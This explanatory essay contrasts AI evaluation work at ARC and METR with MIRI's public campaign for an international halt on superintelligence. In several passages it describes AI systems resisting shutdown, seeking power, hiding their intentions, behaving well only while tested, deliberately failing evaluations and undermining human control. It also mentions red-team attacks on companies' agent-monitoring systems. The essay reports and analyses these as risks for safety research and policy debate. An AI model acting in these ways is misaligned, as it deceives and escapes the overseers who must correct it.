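# Testing AI from the inside or campaigning for a halt: two strategies for reducing AI risk

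## Who the two camps are and how they parted

AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most mental work. Some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control, but they disagree about what to do. Some work with AI companies and governments, testing models and trying to strengthen their safeguards. Others campaign in public for an enforced international halt to progress towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) until developers can build it safely.

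Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes are among the best-known people on the testing side. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit, leads the campaign for a halt. Both organisations have spent years on technical research into the same problem.

### Four terms

That problem is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The system is a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, and training strengthens whatever produces high-scoring output. Nobody can yet tell from these numbers what the finished system is trying to do. The Alignment Research Center explains that a powerful model trying to manipulate or deceive people could cause great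 harm, so the aim is to train models that are helpful and honest.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. This can happen without anyone wanting it. METR, the nonprofit Barnes founded to test advanced models, points out that decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or might see it and fail to coordinate.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan how her team designs one. The evaluators begin with a story of how something very bad might happen. They work out what an AI would have to do for the story to come true, then turn one of those activities into a task that a computer can run and score many times. If the worry is that AI could speed up AI research without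 human help, they might ask a model to make another AI system cheaper to run, and compare the saving with what a top engineer could achieve in a day. If the model matched the engineer, METR would say that the model's developer needed to take serious precautions.

Even a test this small can mislead. An engineer from the AI company Anthropic scored zero on a task of this kind after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that did not work. A model could score low through similar bad luck.

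A theory of change sets out the steps by which someone expects their work to achieve its goal. A tester expects evaluations to reveal a danger early enough for a developer or government to act on it. A campaigner expects that informing the public and officials will push governments into an agreement that binds every country able to build superintelligence. Either plan can fail at any step, and much of the argument between the camps is about which steps are most likely to fail.

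### MIRI's turn from research to campaigning

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is nearly the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in reasoning well and in risks to humanity's survival. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal goal-directed reasoner would behave, and in 2017 it started a second, more engineering-heavy programme.

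In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the second programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better.

MIRI settled on politics in 2023 and explained the decision publicly in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time. But the public and policymakers were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon,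 MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that goal, and continued research, which would probably be a lower priority than the other two. It thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new order of priorities. One colleague objected that research was MIRI's real strength, and expected to achieve more over the next few years by influencing decision-makers at the AI companies.

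MIRI still held its new priorities in 2026, when *Announcing: AI StopWatch* described its work since the "strategy pivot" as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt.

### The Alignment Research Center and METR

Christiano was already writing about alignment in 2016, before he joined an AI company. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. He founded ARC in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting researcher's account, gives the same year and describes ARC's reputation for unusually abstract work. Filan (2021) introduced Christiano as a researcher at ARC in an interview that December.

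ARC soon had a second, much more practical project, a team called ARC Evals that tested what new language models could do. Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team, which evaluated GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Barnes moved from running METR to heading its research in April 2024. She has since taken charge again, and METR's *Beth Barnes* lists her as founder and chief executive.

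Between those two announcements, on 26 September 2023, the team published its case for responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer publicly commits to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of danger. Anthropic had just adopted the first one. Barnes's team was asking developers to say in advance what would make them stop in the same year that MIRI decided to seek a halt by treaty.

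Christiano went into government in April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His staff profile, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), dates from 17 April. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities relevant to national security. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Christiano served as technical lead under both names.

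In August 2026 Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as ARC's executive director, while still advising governments and AI developers and working one day a week at CAISI. Within weeks he was also appointed to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), published on 9 September, less precisely described him as joining both boards.

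### The older technical disagreement

Before they disagreed over treaties and tests, Christiano and MIRI disagreed over whether researchers can learn to align dangerous systems by practising on weaker ones. Yudkowsky was pessimistic in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that sciences tend to find their simple, robust methods only after decades of trying worse ones. People could solve alignment too with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but they will get no second attempt with the first AI able to overpower humanity, and its makers will have only immature methods. Christiano replied in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that there is one critical try but argued that researchers can learn from experiments before it. They can build toy versions of the failures they fear, including an AI that behaves well only to deceive its programmers, and find out what fixes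 them. He also expected developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, so that no method would have to work across a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones. He worried more that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

The people in this dispute shared most of their fears. Christiano's reply opens with nineteen points of agreement. He too thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, and that many projects meant to help with alignment did not address the hard parts. He also agreed that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy to achieve, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed.

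He has since made some concessions on the technical question. In *Returning to ARC* he wrote that one could hope to learn from watching today's methods break down, but that "at this point I wouldn't bet on it". He still thinks it more likely than not that those methods could, in principle, carry developers through to broadly superhuman AI, but he fears developers will apply them too poorly for that to matter.

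### Degrees of being inside

"Insider" is a loose word for the testing camp, because its members have held very different positions. Barnes worked on models as an OpenAI employee, helping to set safety targets and checking code-writing models for misalignment before release. A civil servant tests models for the state. Christiano's board seat comes with a place on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company. These roles can also conflict. Because of the board seat, Christiano must now stand aside at CAISI from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, the work the government first hired him to lead.

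METR is further removed from the developers. It is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, although those companies give it extensive free use of their models. It can still get deep access to a developer's systems. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave public written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents.

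The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer tests models. It lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and they work on theory. They want to explain, step by step, why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. A good enough explanation might expose a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training, which is hard to catch by watching its behaviour. Christiano regards this work as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail. It is closer to MIRI's former research than to METR's tests.

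MIRI addresses the public through a daily news channel, talks and interviews, but it also does technical policy work for the officials who would have to carry out a halt. Its Technical Governance Team works on improving regulation and on making sure that governments could shut down dangerous AI development if they agreed to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI.

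Both camps also include people who want to slow AI development. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano argued as a private citizen that AI companies should pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while the companies were still building it, which would make it too risky for the companies to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He would end the pause once security was good enough, while MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

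## The case for testing AI in cooperation with labs and governments

Supporters of testing think a bad result can reduce risk if the developer or a government acts on it, but they don't expect it to stop a company by itself. They expect an evaluator to get access to a model, measure what it can do and whether its safeguards work, and publish the findings. The developer then has to keep a promise it made in advance, or a government learns enough to step in, and the next model is released later or with better safeguards.

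People who hold this view disagree about who should act on the findings. In 2023 many of them hoped that developers would bind themselves with public commitments. METR now describes its purpose more broadly, as giving trustworthy evidence to anyone who can act on it. Others have gone to work in government. All of these approaches depend on the early steps succeeding.

### From access to action

An evaluator can test only what a company is willing to show. In 2025 Barnes told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that outside oversight must not fall too far behind the models that companies hold internally. Barnes told Filan that METR had first worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no official role in reporting what it found, and had to ask permission afterwards to publish research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes stronger access for its first Frontier Risk Report, when Anthropic, Google,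 Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used those models.

Companies have their own reason to agree to outside testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An evaluator can see the evidence and publish a conclusion, but this depends on the evaluator keeping secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

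A company can still refuse to give testers access. Barnes has written that METR is limited more by developers' willingness to share access than by its own staffing. She thought this was especially true of help that would take METR little time, such as reviewing a draft safety policy or placing an observer inside the company.

The measurements then have to be right. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. In a reply to Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), someone who helped draft the test method for Anthropic's first safety policy said that a model should count as passing a task if it succeeds just 10% of the time. Testers should spend about $1,000 of computing on each task, and should first give the model extra training on similar practice tasks. When METR tested GPT-4, it also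 forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of the model than METR's testers had. The public's gains were at the low end of the forecast. Even so, Barnes told Filan, METR had no systematic way to be confident that nobody would find a trick its testers had missed.

A model that recognises a test creates a harder problem, because it could behave well only while people are checking. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano described one way to look for this. Testers would collect examples of dangerous situations from the laboratory and from real use, and train the model to distinguish the two sets. If it still could not, its good behaviour in the laboratory would be some evidence that it would also behave well in real use. Christiano expected this method to fail once models became capable enough. Testers would then have to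 work out what the model was paying attention to, which is much closer to the theoretical research he has now returned to.

The warning also has to come early, so METR looked for the first ability that could make a model dangerous without much human help. One candidate was autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to acquire resources, copy itself and deal with unfamiliar obstacles. Barnes gave Filan another reason to watch for it. A tester spends a limited sum trying to find out whether a model can, for instance, help design a biological weapon. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could try far more approaches, so the earlier test would no longer be good evidence of what it can't do.

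Once a result is published, readers have to understand and believe it. METR (2025) described this difficulty with its own study finding that software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR had recently shown that AI systems were improving rapidly and could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. It worried that readers would take the new study to mean that AI was not very capable, so it tried to describe the study accurately at any length, from a single sentence to the full paper.

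An evaluator also has to be independent to be believed. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and for companies to bring in several organisations and let them disagree in public.

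Someone then has to act, which Christiano considered the weakest step. In his replies to readers in 2023, he wrote that managing dangers seemed extremely difficult even after they appeared, and that almost all of the risk came from failing to manage them. He worried much less about a catastrophe arriving before anyone detected the danger.

### Commitments that a test can trigger

Responsible scaling policies were an attempt to settle the response before the test. Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk began working on the idea in late 2022. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, asks a developer to set out:

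- limits: which test results would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to make models more capable
- protections: which existing safeguards it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation: how it will promptly catch early signs that a model is reaching a limit
- response: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and it cannot improve its protections quickly
- accountability: how outsiders can check that it is keeping its promises, and how it will avoid changing them hastily or in secret

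METR's main example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would have to keep the model out of use, even internally, if it could not prevent misuse. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with this ability until its security improved. METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the development of such a model.

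METR argued that people could support such a policy whatever they thought of the risk. Those who believed AI was already close to catastrophic abilities could expect the tests to halt development soon, while those who thought the fears overblown could expect models to pass and development to continue. METR acknowledged that this holds only if the tests are accurate, and it was unsure whether anyone could build tests that reliably detected early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

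Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, made a similar argument in 2023. In a passage quoted in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thought a much broader group might agree to a pause under stated conditions than to an immediate one, and that this agreement would make good regulation easier to achieve. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* itself, Karnofsky (2026) described three goals. A company that had publicly tied its next model to better safeguards would work hard on them, if only to avoid embarrassment. Regulators could later borrow what worked. Companies and outsiders would also come closer to agreeing on what the dangers were and whether models had reached them. He says he never counted a large voluntary pause among the core goals.

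Barnes told Filan that METR had first tried to write one standard stating which safeguards every developer needed in each situation, but the companies were too different. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data, while OpenAI would have had to build much of this from scratch. Any common rule was either full of exceptions or far stricter than necessary. METR settled for letting each company set its own limits, and relied on outsiders to read them closely and complain, hoping that public pressure would tighten them.

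Christiano was fairly pleased with the first result. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he praised Anthropic for naming specific test results that would require it to adopt stronger protections. He put the chance of reaching this threshold before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. But Anthropic could change the policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval, and he wanted effective independent oversight of such changes.

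Christiano also made the much larger claim that very good policies of this kind, carried out effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. One reader objected that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, which could not reduce the risk that much if alignment was very hard. Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI, and that good standards would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. The tenfold figure includes the effect of laws and agreements that did not exist, so it would be far too high as an estimate of what companies could achieve through voluntary promises.

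The obvious weakness was competition, because a careful developer that paused might fall behind a careless one. METR therefore proposed an escape clause. A developer could continue past its limits if rivals' progress made the risk unacceptably high and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on every developer. METR hoped that such an extraordinary announcement would help bring about the government action that the developer had failed to get by other means.

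Karnofsky has since concluded that this plan relied too heavily on the tests. It depended on models crossing a recognisable line early enough that serious risk could still be prevented, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show convincingly that a model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous. A company that stopped work during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, a change that Karnofsky led.

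None of these writers offered the policies as an alternative to law. METR revised its text a month after publication because readers feared it would seem to favor conditional pauses over an immediate worldwide pause that governments could reliably enforce. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano agreed that a lasting global pause, including limits on making computer hardware, would reduce risk further, but he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about the effects of pausing large training runs in the West alone, since this could push development into laxer countries and lead to faster progress later. He did not want a global pause to be the only option considered.

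### An expert body that is ready when politics changes

METR can do useful work even if no company has promised anything. Its mission is to find and publish evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". METR reasons that once danger is obvious, events could move too quickly for people to respond, so people need warnings beforehand and a way to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk.

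In a 2026 reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter from inside METR argues that an organisation that understands the technology could help politicians act sensibly if they become much more willing to act than they are now. Its staff could also examine a company's safeguards and find faults that the company had missed. After a warning shot, in which a model misbehaves alarmingly without causing a catastrophe, the organisation could make it more likely that the public hears about the incident and that someone analyses it properly. The commenter wants METR to be "boring and neutral and straightforward", and to explain rather than persuade.

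Barnes had described a modest form of this role to Filan in 2024, saying that somebody outside the companies should at least be able to judge whether a safety test really showed that a model was safe. In other industries, such as car manufacturing, different people may design the measurements, run the crash tests and check the paperwork. METR concentrated on designing the measurements and left open who would eventually do the rest.

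This approach needs political interest to arrive before the catastrophe, but it does not rely on a promise to make a company stop. Signs of that interest had appeared by September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that industry and policy people were looking for trustworthy ways to regulate AI. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though the pledge did not oblige anyone to act on what the evaluators found. METR already had methods, staff and several years of dealings with the companies. Without an organisation like it, companies wanting to keep the pledge would have had far fewer evaluators to work with.

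An expert body must also be large enough for the work. In a May 2026 statement reproduced in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* (2026), Barnes wrote that METR and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced". They were struggling to build tests quickly enough, read all of developers' safety claims, and carry out the assessments that companies and governments wanted.

One critic who replied to Karnofsky found METR's plan hard to follow. Much of METR's effort seemed to go into measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, and the critic could not see how this would make the world safer, though they thought helping people understand the situation was generally good. The complaint has some force, because a promise to pause at a stated limit at least specifies what should happen next, whereas a well-informed public might do nothing or demand something that does not help. METR accepts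 that uncertainty so that its work can be useful in political conditions that nobody can predict.

### Testing by the state

Governments can bring expertise that a small nonprofit lacks. They employ many of the experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Barnes told Filan that METR did little testing for these dangers because other people knew those subjects better.

CAISI, the US institute that Christiano joined in 2024, is part of NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The British institute's researchers test advanced models, publish tools that other testers can use and advise the government.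 When founded, neither institute had the legal power to demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer.

Supporters of government testing therefore have to expect it to help first through what officials learn, and only later through legal power. Officials who have tested models can judge what companies tell them and write standards that a later law might enforce. In 2023, METR hoped that regulators could learn from companies' experience with their own policies, and even hire the people who had carried them out. Governments could also encourage more companies to make voluntary commitments. Barnes told Filan that the British government had pushed for safety policies at its AI Safety Summit, and that several companies promised to write them at the following summit in Seoul.

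The public institutes and the private evaluators also support each other. According to METR, the British institute is a partner and a funder, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's aim to design tests that a government, a company or another evaluator could run.

Testing can slow AI development only if legislators eventually grant the powers to restrict it, though a testing institute can help a government design the rules. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano suggested that governments could require more protection before a developer trained a model larger than any that existed, which might impose a long delay if the protection was hard to build. They could also limit how quickly developers increase the computing power used in training, giving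 society more time to adapt. He thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

### What a developer can do before a treaty

By September 2026, Christiano thought a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control might be very near. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he described as rough statements of belief.

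Christiano's main fear was that AI systems would take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems able to fully automate the research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then be better researchers, and would build still better systems. Within six months of full automation, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

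He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he believed that doing so would need coordination within and between countries. He joined because he thought developers could do a great deal before that coordination was in place. They can improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, and openly share evidence about the risks and how well their protections work. They can also start agreeing on common safety standards that governments could build on. These steps could lower the risk now and make an international agreement easier to reach.

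This plan relies more on individual judgement than the 2023 policies did. Christiano's statement gives no test result that would require OpenAI to slow down. Instead, the plan depends on a board and management willing to accept delay when the evidence justifies it, and he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously they took the issues. But he also wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. So by his own account, a company with a concerned researcher on its board still needs independent evaluators.

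### Whether evaluators make the race look safer than it is

Critics object that evaluators help make a dangerous race respectable but have no power to stop it. Akash Wasil complained that the message of responsible scaling policies could sound like "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". One reader of Christiano's 2023 post argued that the policies created a perception of safety, distracted from other efforts to prevent harm and helped companies shape their own regulation.

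Three years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority over the company that Anthropic could not revoke. Presenting METR as a real check could therefore undermine the case for oversight with legal force.

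METR agrees with many of these factual claims. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that METR had no power to tell companies what to do and should not be taken as reassuring the public that they were behaving well. Barnes has also written that METR does not want to "safety-wash" the companies by accident. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies that METR had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, or had meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. These statements are clear, but METR cannot make a company repeat them. Amodei made the comparison two years after Barnes had rejected a much weaker version of it.

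The stronger reply is that the race would continue without evaluators, and the public would know less about it. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that a published policy gives outsiders something specific to criticise, which makes it easier to demand stronger rules. He said he had mostly promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. He also accepted that the word "responsible" could create a false sense of security, and that people could reasonably refuse to call a private company responsible if it imposed even a 1% risk of extinction. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he believed they made regulation harder.

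Barnes has also been willing to alarm people. In the statement that Haggstrom reproduced, she wrote that experts were "not on top of" the situation, that AI capable of causing human extinction could arrive within a few years, and that any reasonable civilisation would be going much more slowly. Haggstrom took her warning especially seriously because she had seen so much of what the leading companies were doing. He used it to argue for binding international agreements, citing MIRI's proposal as an example.

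## The case for campaigning in public for a halt

MIRI thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will probably cause human extinction, whether the builder is a reckless company or a well-meaning government. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. MIRI wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, because tests and more cautious companies could not remove the danger while someone else was free to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to general readers in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

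### Four premises

The argument has four main premises: AI will pass human level, it will pursue goals, current methods will not give it the right goals, and people will not be able to undo the first serious failure.

MIRI expects AI to spend little time at human level before passing it. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, overtook every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. Biology also limits people in ways that don't limit computers. The birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, and this held back the growth of the human brain. But a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems can also help to improve AI, so progress could accelerate.

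MIRI's second premise requires only that an AI keep changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. The AI need not have feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. It always plays to win, and if its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Companies want AI that can handle long engineering projects in the same way. But anyone who shuts such a system down or gives it a new goal stops it from achieving the old one, so a capable system would tend to resist. It would also tend to gather power and resources, because they help with almost any goal.

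None of this would matter much if the goals were good. MIRI thinks developers have no reliable way to ensure that they are, because training shapes what a system visibly does, and good behaviour does not prove good goals. Evolution, for instance, selected people for leaving descendants, but people acquired a taste for sugar and fat, among other things. That taste led them to nourishing food until they invented junk food. An AI might likewise acquire a goal that fits its developers' wishes during training but departs from them once it is clever enough to find new options. If developers reject systems whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with ones whose dangerous thoughts are harder to see.

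An AI with the wrong goals could kill people without hating them. It might use up what they need to live, or get rid of them because they could build a rival AI. MIRI's minimum estimate of its strength is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, though MIRI expects them to need far fewer than people do. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

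MIRI argues that trade would not give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans alive if it could gain more by taking what they have. People, for example, did not go on trading with horses after they had cars. MIRI is replying to people who hope that humans would survive as trading partners, because even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade.

### Why only a halt would be enough

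MIRI's third and fourth premises are that researchers will not solve alignment in the time available and that success with weaker systems will not carry over to superintelligence. Without these, someone could accept the first two premises and still expect developers to solve alignment along the way. MIRI argues that many of the hardest problems do not appear while systems are too weak to be dangerous, so researchers cannot practise solving them. It thinks solving alignment could take several generations. If the lessons from weaker systems did carry over, as Christiano argued in 2022, companies could experiment and slow down when necessary, and a halt would be one option among several.

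The halt has to be international because a superintelligence would endanger everyone wherever it was built. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries might gain a couple of years.

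Critics have focused on the same claims. A Lawfare review of the book called its central thesis unproven because the book had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system. One reader who commented on *The Problem* thought its argument depended on AI improving extremely fast once it neared human level. If researchers first had, say, three years to work with nearly human-level systems, they might learn a great deal and get those systems to help with alignment.

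Scher and colleagues think it would be reckless to count on such help, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. But they accept that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now. This position is more modest than the claim that extinction is nearly certain, and their case for a halt does not depend on that claim. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts accept, would be enough to justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

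That version of the case can persuade many more people, but it needs further arguments to support it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has more to lose from decades without more advanced AI, and more reason to ask whether a milder measure could reduce the risk. MIRI argues that no milder measure is reliable, and specifically that tests are not.

### Why MIRI will not rely on tests

A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one set of tests on a common type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

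Barnett and Thiergart, who were both at MIRI, think testers could in principle cope with this when the danger is human misuse. The testers would only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. They might do this by testing versions without safety training, as long as nobody stole the model and gave attackers the same advantage.

A misaligned model is harder to test, because it may be better at using its abilities than testers are at finding them. It could also fail tests on purpose. Extra training might force it to show what it can do, but only where people can supply examples, which they can't do for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

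Companies also use tests to predict what their next model will be able to do. They look for a milder "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and if they don't find it, they assume they can safely go a little further. This fails if the dangerous ability follows so quickly that it arrives before the next round of tests, or if one advance produces both abilities at once. A developer that discovers a misuse risk late can still decline to release the model, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a misaligned model and using it inside the company could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

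MIRI's deepest objection is that a test differs from the real situation in the respect that matters most. Giving a job candidate power in a board game, while they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. In a passage in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book's authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that people can safely test an AI only while it sees no realistic chance to kill everyone, but the AI that has to be safe does see one. Strong theories of how a space probe will behave sometimes let engineers build one that works the first time in conditions they could not reproduce on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have nothing comparable.

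This argument is strong against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but much weaker against treating a failed test as a reason to act. Barnett and Thiergart agree that alarming results can give governments shared evidence and build support for restrictions, and they recommend testing for that purpose. They object to waiting for such a result, which may come too late or never. The limits they describe also apply only to methods that judge a system by its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center is instead trying to explain what happens inside a network, though MIRI doubts that even good tools of that kind would make superintelligence safe.

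### From public warning to treaty

MIRI's campaign is meant to persuade the public and officials, through plain warnings, that the danger is real, so that politicians can call for a halt without seeming extreme. Their governments would then negotiate an agreement that lets each check that the others are complying, which would give researchers the time they need. Yudkowsky and Soares would use some of this time to make people more intelligent, and would leave alignment to those people.

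In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, because some politicians cannot judge the technical claims themselves. Public concern would give elected politicians a reason to act. MIRI also planned to keep arguing with technical experts, partly so that someone would hold its claims to a high standard. Newspaper articles and interviews would attract attention, and a website and a short book would give people something to read next.

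People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility for requests that politicians might grant. MIRI decided against this for three reasons. Other groups were already taking the cautious approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. Audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Above all, a softened message could not justify such a drastic request, since a politician who has heard only that AI "poses challenges" has no reason to support a worldwide ban. MIRI accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings. It wanted to "shatter" the Overton window (the range of political views people can express without seeming extreme), while other campaigners hoped to shift it.

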